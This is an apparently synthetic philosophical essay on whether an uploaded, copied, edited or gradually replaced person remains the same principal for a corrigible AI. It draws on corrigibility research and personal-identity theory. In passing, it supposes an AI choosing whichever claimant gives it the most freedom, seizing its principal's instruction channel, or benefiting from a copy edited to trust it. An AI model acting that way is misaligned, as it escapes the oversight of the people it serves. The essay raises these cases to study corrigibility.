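# Whether an uploaded, copied or emulated human remains the same principal for an AI

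## The person an AI defers to and the ways that person can be copied

An AI agent's principal is the person whose instructions and corrections it exists to follow. The term comes from economics and law, which both study what happens when an agent acts for a principal and the two know or want different things. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies ideas from both fields to AI systems that increasingly work as personal assistants and virtual coworkers. A human principal is ordinarily one person with one body, so it is easy to tell who the principal is.

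Brain emulation is an imagined technology in which a computer program reproduces the working of a particular person's brain from a scan. The resulting emulation, or upload, might remember the person's childhood and expect to go on using her bank account. Engineers might also copy an emulation, edit it, or replace a living brain with artificial parts. Each procedure would leave a being that could claim to be the original person, and others could dispute the claim. An AI that served the original would then have to decide whom to treat as its principal, and it could gain by recognising whichever claimant gave it the most freedom.

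Much of the research on how an AI should relate to its principal is about corrigibility, an AI's tendency to let the principal correct it, redirect it or shut it down. On the podcast Doom Debates, Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described a corrigible agent as one that robustly keeps its human principal in charge. The closest human comparison he gave was a good personal assistant, who checks with the boss on decisions that are the boss's to make and passes on facts the boss may have missed. In his view, an off switch is only part of corrigibility, since an AI with a working off switch might still manipulate the person who controls it.

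*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes building models whose overriding objective is to empower "designated human principals" to guide, correct and control them. Jeremy Gillen, who debated Harms on a podcast, doubts that developers could achieve this by finding and patching failures of corrigibility one after another. Even if they could, "designated" would still need explaining, because someone designates a principal once and the AI has to identify the same principal from then on, whatever has happened to her since.

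### What "do what Ana says" refers to

Suppose an AI manages the affairs of a woman called Ana. It pays her bills, answers her post, can sell her shares, and shuts down when she tells it to. What "Do what Ana says" means in practice depends on how the AI represents Ana in its model of the world, because the AI receives only keystrokes, sounds and camera images.

The entry for Ana might refer to whoever holds her password, the body with her face and fingerprints, a particular living organism with a particular date of birth, or whoever has her memories and character. At present, all of these descriptions fit the same woman, unless someone has stolen her password. A developer could therefore test the AI on Ana's ordinary life for ten years without learning which of them the AI was using, since each would have produced nearly the same behaviour. Cases in which someone copies or alters Ana would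 distinguish them, but the test doesn't include any.

### How a goal can lose its meaning

Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes a more general form of this problem. He uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment, including the kinds of thing and the possible states the model allows. Programmers can write a goal as a utility function, which gives each state in the ontology a number, higher for better states. If the agent then replaces its ontology with a more accurate one, the old function may have nothing to apply to. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and the agent must resolve it before it can plan towards its goal.

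His example is an agent taught classical physics, whose goal is to keep some region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too. In a quantum model, atoms are not clearly defined objects, and the agent's new ontology may not include them. The agent then can't use its goal to rank any of the states it now considers possible, even though nobody has persuaded it to give the goal up.

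De Blanc considers avoiding the problem by defining the goal over the agent's own inputs, which remain well defined however the agent's view of physics changes. He finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world, and an input signal is a stand-in that the agent may learn to manipulate. The same objection applies to Ana. The goal "Obey whatever arrives on Ana's channel" would remain well defined under any new theory of persons, but an AI could satisfy it by taking over the channel.

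What he tries instead is translation. Call the old ontology O₀, the new one O₁ and the utility function U. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each state of O₁ back to O₀, so that the agent can score a new state s as U(φ(s)). The map may spread one new state over several old ones, with a probability for each, in which case the score is an average. He also builds a second map in the other direction, and chooses the pair so that each model, run through the translation, predicts the other's movements and observations as closely as possible. (He measures the mismatch by Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.)

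He tested the method on a corridor. An agent thinks the corridor has four cells, can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and has the goal of standing at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, a simple search program matched the new right end to the old one, which preserved the goal.

The match was less exact in the middle of the corridor, where the third of the five new cells corresponded about half to the old second cell (0.503) and half to the old third (0.496). This does no harm to an agent that is heading for the right end. But the agent's goal could instead have been to stand in the second cell, with a score of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. De Blanc does not work this case out, but on his numbers the translated goal would give 1 to the new second cell and 0.503 to the third, so the agent would place about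 half value on a cell that nobody had asked it to value.

Something similar could happen to the entry for Ana. The old model contains one Ana, but a model that includes scans and copies contains several things that resemble her, and a translation based on structural resemblance could give some of them a share of her role without anyone having decided that they deserve it. This is little more than an analogy, since de Blanc wrote about physics and corridors, not persons. He also calls his method ad hoc, limited to a certain class of models and too demanding to compute for large ones. Still, his basic point doesn't depend on the method. An agent can learn more about the world without learning how to carry an old goal over into its new model.

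### Five things that could happen to Ana

The original is Ana as she is today, before any copying or replacement. A candidate is any being that might count as the AI's principal afterwards.

Suppose a scan destroys Ana's brain and a laboratory then starts an emulation from the data. The emulation is the only candidate for the AI's principal, and there is no living Ana to compare it with. If the scan instead leaves her unharmed, the AI could receive instructions about her shares from both Ana and an emulation with her memories up to the scan.

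In gradual replacement, surgeons swap parts of a person's brain for artificial ones, a few at a time over some years, while the brain keeps working. There is only one candidate for the AI's principal at any moment, and there is no particular day when a different person seems to take the original's place.

An edited copy is an emulation whose memories, traits or values somebody has changed on purpose. The change might remove a grief or make the copy less suspicious of its AI. It matters whether Ana, a company or the AI itself did the editing.

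Lastly, a company might train a model on twenty years of her messages, without scanning her brain. The resulting model, a replica, may write just as she does and be able to recount what she told her sister in March, but lack most of what she never wrote down. Developers can already build replicas, but nobody can yet emulate a human brain.

Likeness alone cannot show that a candidate is Ana. Philosophers distinguish exact likeness from numerical identity, which is being one and the same thing. Two coins fresh from the same die may be exactly alike and still be two coins. Numerical identity doesn't require likeness either, since Ana at six and Ana at sixty are one person despite being very different. When Ana comes home from the harmless scan, her emulation might match her in every memory and habit, but there would still be two of them. Philosophers disagree about what else would show that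 a candidate is Ana. Some hold that a person goes where her mind goes, and others that she goes where her body goes.

### Three questions about a candidate

An AI whose principal, Ana, has been uploaded needs to find out whether the upload is the same person as Ana, whether it has the authority over the AI that Ana had, and how to check either one. People tend to ask the first question and expect its answer to settle the other two.

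The first of these matters a good deal, and not only for Ana. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli asks what "us" means in the familiar claim that AI may kill us all, and why the word could not also cover some AI systems. The answer is connected with one's theory of what a person is.

Authority can be separate from identity even in everyday life. If Ana gives her brother a power of attorney, he can direct her affairs without being Ana. If she develops dementia, she is still Ana, but a court may give someone else the power to make her decisions. The same separation appears in stories Harms wrote to illustrate corrigibility, in which an agent called Cora serves a man called Prince. If Prince appoints a successor, Cora becomes corrigible to the successor, even though the successor isn't Prince. So proving that Ana's emulation is not Ana would not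 settle whether the AI should obey it, because she may have named it as her successor before the scan.

Even if philosophers and courts agreed on everything else, verifying a candidate's identity would still be difficult. Most of the obvious tests, such as her voice, her turns of phrase or the name of her first school, measure likeness, so a faithful emulation would pass them as easily as the living woman. Records of where a candidate came from might work better, if the AI can trust whoever keeps them. The AI also runs the check, so its report is less credible if one outcome would give it a more lenient principal.

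### Harms's open problems and what came after

In 2024 Harms published a list of open problems in corrigibility, several of which bear directly on Ana's case. He asked how brittle the link between an agent and its principal is in practice, and how much we should worry that the agent will get the wrong idea of who its principal is. He also asked how to formalise the principal's death, after which he wanted the agent to leave a message and shut down, unless it was in the middle of a task.

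The destructive scan makes that rule hard to apply. If the scan killed Ana, her AI should write its note and stop. If she survived as the emulation, the AI should wait for her next instruction, because stopping would desert her. Wording the shutdown procedure more carefully won't help an AI that has no way to decide whether she survived.

Another question on the list was why the principal's order today takes priority over her order yesterday. If there is only one Ana, it is natural to say that she changed her mind. If an emulation of Ana cancels the living Ana's most recent request, that may be Ana changing her mind or a different person overriding her. Harms also asked whether a team of people can be a principal at all. An AI with two Anas would face an unusual version of that question.

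Harms sketched how a corrigible agent should behave when its concept of its principal splits into several. The agent, Cora, has always modelled her principal, Prince, as one persisting thing. On reflection, she distinguishes between the pattern of his mind, the body that carries it, his continuity over time, his legal identity, and his memories and values, so "what Prince wants" becomes ambiguous. She treats the ambiguity as a warning sign and tells Prince about it, rather than adopting the reading that seems most natural to her. In the meantime, she keeps as close as she can to her old way of seeing him. When he cannot follow the philosophy, she offers to write down her thoughts and then shut down.

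This seems right as far as it goes, and its main advantage is that it keeps the AI from deciding who its own principal is. But the AI needs someone like the Prince to report to. Ana's AI could follow Cora's example before a scan, while there is one undisputed Ana. After a destructive scan, there is nobody undisputed left to tell. After a harmless scan, the conservative reading clearly points to the living woman. It gives no clear answer in gradual replacement, where the old way of seeing Ana fits a little less well each year and there is no obvious moment to raise the alarm. The sketch also describes the desired behaviour without giving a method for producing it.

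Later work on the proposal has not supplied one. In 2025 Harms withdrew the formal measure of a principal's power that he had offered alongside the list, after finding that an AI could score well on it while ruining the world. He added that he now expected developers to run out of visible flaws to fix long before they had an agent whose corrigibility could survive a change of ontology. In an interview recorded in October 2025, he told Wiblin that essentially no empirical work had followed his proposal, and that there were no benchmarks or training runs to test it.

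*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay mainly about manipulation, raises a more radical doubt. It argues that ordinary notions of obedience and manipulation assume a kind of free will in which a person's wants are the ultimate source of their actions. An AI that came to model people accurately would see those wants as results of biology and circumstance, which anyone can influence, and would find it hard to distinguish serving a person's will from shaping it. One commenter objected that any general problem-solver made of smaller ones must somehow stop its parts from overwriting each other's goals, so some natural notion of non-manipulation probably exists. The commenter conceded that this argument does not show what that notion is.

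If the essay is even partly right, the AI could become unable to tell what Ana wants while still knowing who she is. With the edited copy, both her identity and her wants are in doubt. Suppose someone alters Ana's emulation so that it trusts the AI completely, and the AI then does everything the emulation asks. Deciding whether the AI is obeying Ana or whoever edited her requires knowing whether the emulation is Ana and whether its new trust counts as hers.

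## Arguments over whether a person follows the mind or the body

Philosophers disagree about whether a person's mind or body must continue for the person to still exist. A few say that something beyond both must continue. These views are easiest to test on a destructive scan, because it leaves only one candidate for being the original person. Suppose technicians slice up and record Ana's brain on Monday. On Tuesday a laboratory starts an emulation, which remembers being Ana and tells her AI to sell some shares.

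*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) uses "criterion of identity" to mean what being the same thing consists in, not a way of telling whether something is the same. Most of the arguments below are about criteria in this sense.

### Memory and chains of memory

The classic argument that a person follows the mind comes from Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, which distinguishes a man from a person. A man is a living animal of a certain form, and he stays the same man as long as the same life continues, even as the matter in his body changes. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places, and it extends as far back as its consciousness of past actions. Locke thought that if a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought the prince's memories with it, the result would be the same person as the prince. He would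 still be the same man as the cobbler, and everyone else would take him for the cobbler.

By this standard Ana's emulation isn't the same human being, since no animal life continues in it, but it could still be the same person. Locke held that a self remains the same as long as its consciousness does, whatever it is made of, and the emulation remembers Ana's past as its own.

Locke could not rule out the danger that a thinking being might remember doing something that someone else did. Until people understood minds better, he relied on the goodness of God, who would not let such an error transfer one creature's reward or punishment to another. Companies that edit emulations would offer no comparable guarantee.

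The best-known objection is about forgetting. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, Reid describes a boy who is beaten at school for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy standard as an officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the beating. The general remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the beating. On Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible because identity is transitive, meaning that if a is b and b is c, then a is c.

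Reid also complained that Locke had mixed up identity with the evidence for it. Ana's memory of her first day at school is good evidence that she is the person who was there, but it doesn't make her that person. This complaint is more awkward for an AI than Reid's first one. A scanner copied the memory into the emulation, so the emulation would have it on Tuesday whether or not Ana had survived.

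Parfit's repair deals with the forgetful general. He begins with direct psychological connections, such as the memory of an experience, an intention that someone later carries out, or a belief that persists. Psychological connectedness consists of these connections and comes in degrees. Several thousand of them may link Ana today to Ana yesterday. Parfit doesn't think anyone can say precisely how many are enough for her to be the same person, but he claims that there are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. He calls this strong connectedness.

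Strong connectedness has the same fault as Locke's test, since Ana at sixty has few direct links to Ana at six. So Parfit uses it to define psychological continuity, which consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Continuity is transitive, so the general is continuous with the boy by way of the officer, regardless of what he has forgotten.

This solution allows a lot of change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ordinary day preserves 2,000 connections, so 1,000 are enough. Someone edits Ana's emulation once a day, and each edit preserves 1,200, or 60 per cent, of its connections to the day before. Every edit passes, so the chain is unbroken. But if each edit cuts connections at random, only about 8 per cent of those to the first emulation remain after five days (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Ordinary people also lose most of their direct connections to their earlier selves, but over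 decades, and usually without anyone choosing which ones.

Parfit's full test also requires that no other person be continuous with Ana in the same way, which matters once there are two copies, and that the continuity have the right kind of cause. He illustrates the second condition with a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. The climber's companion later tells him what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years later, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but his impression comes from being told about it, not from hearing it, so it isn't a memory.

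There are three versions of the test, which differ over the cause, and they give different results for Ana:

- On the Narrow version the cause must be the normal one, which includes the continued existence of the brain. Ana died on Monday.
- On the Wide version any reliable cause will do. She survived if the scanner is reliable.
- On the Widest version any cause will do. She survived even if the scanner usually fails and happened to work for her.

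The Narrow version might appeal to someone worried about edited copies. Under it, radical and unwanted changes from direct tampering with the brain break the continuity of a person's character, while equally large changes from growing older do not. But its requirement of a normal cause also rules out survival through a scan. Anyone who relaxes that requirement so that Ana can survive uploading will need another reason to reject the edited copy.

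Parfit prefers the two wider versions. His main example is teletransportation, in which a scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's brain and body while recording the state of every cell, and a machine on Mars builds an exact duplicate out of new matter. Some people think this is a fast way to travel, and others think the traveller dies and somebody else wakes up with his memories. Parfit then changes the story so that a new scanner leaves the traveller alive but damages his heart. He has a few days left and can talk over a video link to his duplicate, who promises to look after his children and finish his book. In this case, the traveller and his duplicate seem clearly to be two people.

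Even so, Parfit argues that having such a duplicate is about as good as ordinary survival. If he is right, Ana may have little reason to care whether the emulation is strictly her. An AI instructed to obey Ana would still need to know whether it is, because the instruction refers to her and not to whatever she has reason to care about.

### The brain and the animal

The usual test of whether most physical objects remain the same object over time is an unbroken physical history. Parfit's version for persons doesn't require the whole body, since people can live without their limbs or even, on a machine, without their hearts. A later person is Ana if enough of her brain has continued to exist and is now that person's brain, and if nobody else also has enough of it.

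The emulation fails this test however exact it is, because Ana's brain no longer exists. Parfit leaves open whether a watch exists during a month when it lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf. Ana's case differs because the laboratory uses only a record of the slices and doesn't put the original parts back together, as the repairer does.

Animalists think each of us is a human animal, and *Another Argument for Animalism* lists parts of brains among the things they deny we are. If surgeons moved Ana's brain into another body, she would go with it on the brain view but stay behind without it on the animalist view. Animalists also hold, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Animalism and Personal Identity* (2021) explains, that a human animal on life support with no possibility of consciousness is still one of us, and that nobody can outlive their animal by uploading. So if an accident left Ana permanently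 unconscious, she would still be her AI's principal on this view, though she could never give it another order.

The main argument for animalism became widely known through Olson (2003), in *An Argument for Animalism*. Picture Ana in a chair on Sunday, before the scan:

1. A human animal is in the chair.
2. The animal is thinking. It has the same brain as Ana, the same surroundings and the same history, so nothing could explain why she thinks and it doesn't.
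3. Only one being in the chair is thinking, and that is Ana.
4. So Ana is the animal.

A psychological theorist has to reject one of the first three steps. Hardly anyone wants to reject the first and say that there is no animal in the chair. Rejecting the second means explaining why an organism with a healthy human brain does not think, and whether animals such as dolphins do. The remaining option is to accept that there are two thinkers, a person and an animal, which share a brain but differ in what they could survive. Olson's essay *To be human is to be animal* suggests that this may be absurd in itself. It also seems to leave Ana unable to know which of the two she is, since both would have the same thoughts about this.

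Brueckner and Buford challenge that last point in *Thinking Animals and Epistemology*, arguing that Olson's case depends on an implausible premise about what we could know. A psychological theorist might add that "I" refers to the person even when the animal's mouth produces the word, so Ana makes no mistake when she says "I am a person". This seems a possible reply, but it leaves a second thinker in the chair, which some people will find unacceptable.

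Brain transplants also pose a problem for animalists. If Ana would go with her brain in a transplant, she has an ability that no animal has, so she isn't an animal. Olson acknowledges that this reasoning leads most philosophers to reject his view. The dispute between the two physical views makes no difference for the destructive scan, because neither the animal nor the brain is still there on Tuesday.

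### Williams's two descriptions of one experiment

The transplant case supports the view that a person follows the mind or the brain, while the chair case suggests that a person is an animal. *The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) produces a similar conflict by describing a single experiment twice.

In the first description, two people, A and B, enter a machine. Afterwards the person with A's body has B's memories and character, and the person with B's body has A's. Williams calls them the A-body-person and the B-body-person, because saying that A and B "exchanged bodies" would assume the answer. Before they go in, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, selfishly, which person should get which treatment.

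Suppose A wants the money to go to the B-body-person, and B wants it to go to the A-body-person. The experimenter follows B's choice without telling them beforehand. Afterwards the B-body-person, under torture, remembers making A's choice and complains that this isn't what he asked for. The A-body-person remembers making B's choice and is delighted. It seems that A and B have changed bodies, and that each was wise to want the money to go to the person who would have his memories. Williams goes through other combinations of choices, and they support the same conclusion.

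In the second description, someone tells you that he is going to torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten this conversation, and then that you will have forgotten everything else too. This doesn't comfort you, since people can suffer while they have amnesia. He then says that you will have false memories, and finally that they will match the memories of another living person. Williams thinks you would still be frightened, now of the changes to your mind as well as the pain.

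He connects the two descriptions with a series of six cases. In each one, A knows that the experimenter will do what the list describes and then torture the A-body-person:

1. The experimenter gives A total amnesia.
2. He gives A amnesia and changes A's character.
3. He changes A's character and gives A false memories that fit no actual person's life.
4. He does the same, but chooses a character and memories that fit a real person, B.
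5. He copies the character and memories from B's brain and leaves B as he was.
6. He copies them from B's brain, and also copies A's into B.

A clearly has reason to fear the pain in case 1, and it is hard to find a later step that removes that reason. In case 4 the false memories are merely modelled on a real person's, and in case 5 they also come from that person. Case 6 differs from case 5 only in what happens to someone else, not to the A-body-person. Yet case 6 is the original experiment, in which A seemed wise to want the A-body-person to be the one tortured.

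Williams argues that the A-body-person is exactly alike in cases 5 and 6, so if he isn't A in case 6 because A has reappeared in B's body, he isn't A in case 5 either. But nobody else in case 5 could be A, so A would not exist there at all, and we would have to say where in the series he stopped existing. Calling some cases borderline doesn't help A. He can expect to be in pain tomorrow or expect not to be, but Williams can't see what it would be to expect something in between.

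Williams cautiously sided with the body. If he were A and choosing selfishly, he would pass the pain to the B-body-person, though he called this risky. He thought we find the first description persuasive because the experimenter arranged the case so neatly. The experimenter could have stopped at case 5, or made two people with A's memories, and then nobody would have found "changing bodies" so natural.

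The viewpoint also differs, since we watch two other people in the first description and imagine our own future in the second. Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, notes that much of the later discussion has been about what to make of the fact that the first-person description favours the body and the third-person description favours the mind.

Ana's scan can also be described in two ways. Her family could say that she moves onto a computer on Monday. They could also say that technicians destroy her brain on Monday and a company starts a program with her memories on Tuesday. An AI that reasons from whichever description it receives could reach either verdict about the same events, and an AI that writes the description itself has even more freedom to do so.

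Williams's preference for the body carries over less well to uploading. His second description works because a living body is still there to feel the pain, and a destructive scan doesn't leave one. He also allowed that a man might keep his memories if a device stored the information from his brain while someone repaired or even renewed the brain. This is closer to uploading than one would expect from a philosopher who favors the body.

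### Identity as a further fact

Both sides so far assume that once we know everything about Ana's body and mind, we know whether the emulation is Ana. On the further-fact view, we might know all of that and still be missing something. Reid held an early version of this view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*, he held that memory is neither necessary nor sufficient for being the same person, and that nothing else could explain identity either. Other philosophers say the missing thing is a soul, or a purely mental entity of the kind Descartes believed in. Ana would then survive the scan if, and only if, that entity went along with the data.

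Parfit argues against this with evidence from people who have had their brain hemispheres surgically disconnected. In a simplified version of the tests, the patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When asked for the only colour he can see, he writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. There seem to be two streams of experience, and in each he is unaware of the other. Parfit imagines dividing his own mind like this for ten minutes in a physics exam, so that each half can try a different calculation. He would surely be one person throughout. The experiences in both streams would then belong to him, so their belonging to him can't explain why the experiences within each stream are unified.

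If that is right, we don't need a separately existing self to explain the unity of a mind, and Parfit finds no other evidence for one. The argument seems good, but it only removes one reason for believing in such selves, and someone could still believe in them on other grounds, such as religious ones. The further-fact view would be the hardest for an AI to act on, because it could not tell from any scan log or interview whether the further fact held.

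### Chalmers's two arguments about uploading

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, applies these disputes to emulations. He first asks whether an upload would be conscious, because if it isn't, there may be no person there to be Ana. He thinks a perfect functional copy of a brain probably would be conscious, but that this wouldn't make it the same person, just as a perfect twin of his wouldn't be him.

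His argument for pessimism starts with a man called Dave, whom a scan leaves unharmed. There are now two beings, BioDave and DigiDave.

1. When the scan leaves Dave's brain intact, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the brain.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

An optimist could reject the second step and say that DigiDave is Dave only when there is no BioDave with a better claim. Dave's survival would then depend on what happened to someone else, which many people find hard to accept. Chalmers prefers to say that Dave survives as both of them without being strictly identical to either.

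The argument for optimism starts from gradual replacement:

1. Dave survives if artificial parts gradually replace his brain.
2. If he survives that, he survives having the whole brain replaced at once.
3. So he survives instant uploading.

The argument for the second step is that the replacement could be sped up from years to hours, and then to seconds, without the change in speed ever seeming to matter. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that Dave survives a gradual upload because of its intermediate stages, which an instant upload lacks.

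The arguments can't both be sound. Chalmers is instinctively optimistic and more sympathetic to psychological views than to biological ones, but he says he would hesitate before a destructive upload. An AI that confidently said Ana had survived her scan, or that she hadn't, would be claiming more than these arguments support.

### Whether authority has to follow identity

Chalmers supports the first step of the pessimistic argument partly by appealing to Dave's rights. He finds it natural that BioDave should have a claim to Dave's possessions and friends that DigiDave lacks, and to explain this by saying that BioDave is Dave. The same reasoning would give Ana's authority over her AI to whoever is Ana. But BioDave might have the better claim to Dave's house for another reason, such as that the law recognises him and he would otherwise have nowhere to sleep.

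Locke called "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to assign actions, and the credit or blame for them, to whoever should answer for them. On his view, an emulation that remembers signing Ana's loan agreement would be answerable for the loan. But someone can accept that the emulation is responsible for what Ana did in the past without accepting that it may give her AI new orders.

Locke also described courts treating people in a way his own theory of identity doesn't quite support. On that theory, a man who commits an offence while drunk and never remembers it may not be the same person as the offender. The courts punish him anyway, because they can prove what he did and he cannot prove that he has no consciousness of it. Locke thought this just, given how little human judges can know, and left it to the Last Judgement to decide exactly what each person must answer for. Ana's AI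 is in the same position as the court, so it might reasonably follow a rule based on what it can check, even if the rule sometimes gave the wrong answer about identity.

Williams makes a related point when he considers settling his puzzle by convention. Lawyers often have to decide who owns a piece of property after a complicated series of changes, and they can use any reasonable grounds the facts and the law provide. But if A fears that he will be in pain tomorrow, a ruling about which person to call "A" won't help him find out whether he will be. Authority over an AI seems more like ownership of property than like pain, so a document in which Ana names her successor could settle who holds that authority.

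The philosopher David Shoemaker has argued more generally that the practical concerns we attach to identity need not all depend on one relation. Anticipating one's own pain, answering for a past act and receiving compensation for a past injury might each depend on a different one. In Ana's case, her reason to look forward to Tuesday might depend on whether her stream of consciousness continues. Responsibility for her debts might depend on her memories and intentions, and decisions about medical treatment might depend on her living body. Her authority over the AI would then depend on why she had that authority, for instance because she set up the AI or because it was spending her money.

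A good objection to separating the two completely is that if Ana's AI defers to her because the life it manages is hers, her death removes that reason. A document that puts the emulation in charge would then be more like a will, and people write wills differently from instructions to themselves. Ana may have signed hers because she expected to wake up on Tuesday, and she might have left the shares to her sister if she had expected to die.

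Ana could partly meet this objection by writing that the AI should obey the emulation whether or not it is her. That would cover the cases she had foreseen. But the document's authority comes from Ana, so if someone later wanted to cancel it, the AI would have to know who could act as Ana, and her identity would matter again. If the original person made a clear decision in advance, the AI can determine who has authority without determining who is that person. Otherwise, the question of identity is much harder to avoid.

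### What an AI following each test would do

If Ana left no document and her AI gives authority to whoever is Ana, the emulation's order to sell the shares has a different result under each test.

| Test | Is the emulation Ana? | What the AI does | What it would have to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locke's memory test | Yes, as far back as its consciousness reaches | Sells | Whether Ana really did what the emulation remembers doing |
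| Psychological continuity, normal cause | No | Refuses | Whether Ana's brain still exists |
| Psychological continuity, any reliable cause | Yes, if enough connections remain | Sells | How many connections remain, and how reliable the scanner is |
| Psychological continuity, any cause | Yes, if enough connections remain | Sells | How many connections remain |
| Same brain | No | Refuses | Whether enough of Ana's brain is still alive |
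| Animalism | No | Refuses | Whether the animal is still alive |
| Further fact | Unknown | Has no basis for choosing | Something that no observation would reveal |

The tests that lead the AI to refuse are also the easiest to check, since a hospital can usually establish whether a brain or an animal is alive. Counting psychological connections would be far harder, and nobody has a procedure for it. Someone writing a rule about authority can fairly consider how easy a test is to check, though this has no bearing on which test is true of Ana.

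Some philosophers doubt that imaginary cases can tell us which test is true. Parfit quotes Quine's warning that when we ask what makes someone the same person in unprecedented circumstances, we assume that our words have a force beyond what our past needs gave them. Parfit replies that these cases arouse strong beliefs in most of us, and that these are beliefs about ourselves, not about our words. He goes on to argue that some of these beliefs are false, so he can't be treating our reactions as proof, though they are evidence of what people believe about their own survival.

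A thought experiment can do more than that when its target is a definition. Reid's general raises a problem for Locke's test as long as such a man is possible, and an old soldier can certainly forget part of his past. Williams's pair of descriptions also shows that two beliefs many of us hold can't both be right. It doesn't show which one to give up, and Williams said he was not in the least clear which choice would be wise.

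These stories also start from facts that Ana's AI would have to find out. Parfit assumes that the duplicate on Mars is exact, and Chalmers assumes that each artificial part does just what the old one did. The AI would probably have to trust the laboratory's account or run its own tests on the emulation.

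## Arguments about replacing a brain piece by piece

Gradual replacement looks like the easiest case for Ana's AI, because it never has more than one candidate to be its principal. Many people who would refuse a destructive scan think they could survive having their brains replaced slowly. Whether they are right depends partly on what each replacement preserves and partly on how small losses add up.

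### The procedure as Moravec imagined it

*After Life*, an article by the Carnegie Mellon University roboticist Moravec (1989), gives a well-known description of gradual brain replacement. A robot surgeon opens the skull of an awake patient and rests a hand covered in microscopic instruments on her brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and pick up the signals passing between the neurons. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer of tissue and runs it on a computer beside the patient. The surgeon and patient compare the program's signals with the tissue's, and the surgeon adjusts the program until the two nearly match.

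The patient also gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes replace the layer's output to the rest of her brain with the program's. She should notice no difference. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the redundant tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon connects the program to a new body.

The patient's approval of each layer is a less reliable safeguard than it looks. After the first few layers, part of her is already the program, so her verdict depends in part on the program she is testing.

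Chalmers describes a version in which tiny devices each attach to one neuron, learn to imitate it and then replace it. The process could take hours or years.

### Whether experience would fade

The main argument that such a patient would stay conscious comes from Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks. A functional isomorph of a person is a system whose parts affect one another in the same pattern as the parts of that person's brain, in enough detail to guarantee the same behaviour. Chalmers uses himself as the example. With Ana in his place, the argument goes like this:

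1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of Ana, has no experiences.
2. A series of systems connects Ana to Robot, each with a few more neurons replaced by chips that do the same job. They all behave as Ana would.
3. Ana has experiences and Robot has none, so somewhere in the series experience either stops suddenly or fades.
4. It doesn't stop suddenly. One neuron would have to switch off a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature contains a jump like that.
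5. It doesn't fade.
6. So the supposition is false, and Robot has experiences.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. Chalmers imagines Joe, a system halfway along the series, at a basketball game. If experience fades, Joe sees a tepid pink where Ana would see bright red, yet he talks about the bright red uniforms just as she would. He is rational and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this too implausible to accept, though he doesn't call it a contradiction. He is arguing about what could happen under the actual laws of nature, and he says his argument makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't prove it.

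The philosopher John Searle had imagined that the patient would feel herself going blind and want to cry out, but would hear her own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could hold the new belief that she is going blind, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before, and the chips are doing what the neurons they replaced did.

People who deny that they are blind may also be badly mistaken about their own experience. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired and Joe's isn't. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, reports Ned Block's objection that Joe may be impaired too, since the processes he uses to examine his experience are malfunctioning. Calling Joe healthy just because he functions as Ana does would assume what the argument is meant to establish. This objection seems right,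 and it leaves the fifth step dependent on a general expectation that healthy minds know their own experiences.

Mogensen offers a way to reject the conclusion without saying that experience fades. Suppose consciousness is a pattern of activity across the whole brain, and has to be a pattern in neural tissue, much as water has to be H₂O. The pattern stays the same as chips replace neurons, but it becomes less and less clear that it is still brain activity. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether Joe has Ana's vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience in its place. So he has no faded experience to be wrong about, and there is no single neuron whose replacement definitely ends the vivid one. Someone who already thinks consciousness needs living tissue can use this argument to keep that view, but it gives others little reason to adopt it.

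In a companion argument, Chalmers imagines a switch that moves control back and forth between a small part of the brain and a silicon duplicate. If the two produced different experiences, the patient's experience could alternate between red and blue without her noticing, which Chalmers finds absurd. Schwitzgebel (2010) disagrees in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*. He thinks introspection might well miss a real change if what reaches the front of the brain is the same either way.

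Chalmers and these critics agree that a patient with perfect replacement parts will say that nothing has changed, whether or not her experience has. Ana's AI therefore can't find out whether she is still conscious by asking her, although her answers can reveal a faulty part.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that Robot is Ana, since even a perfect twin of Ana would not be Ana. Chalmers therefore argues for survival separately. In his example, perfect parts replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any single month's replacement turns him into someone else. If none does, the man with the wholly artificial brain at the end is Dave, because identity is transitive.

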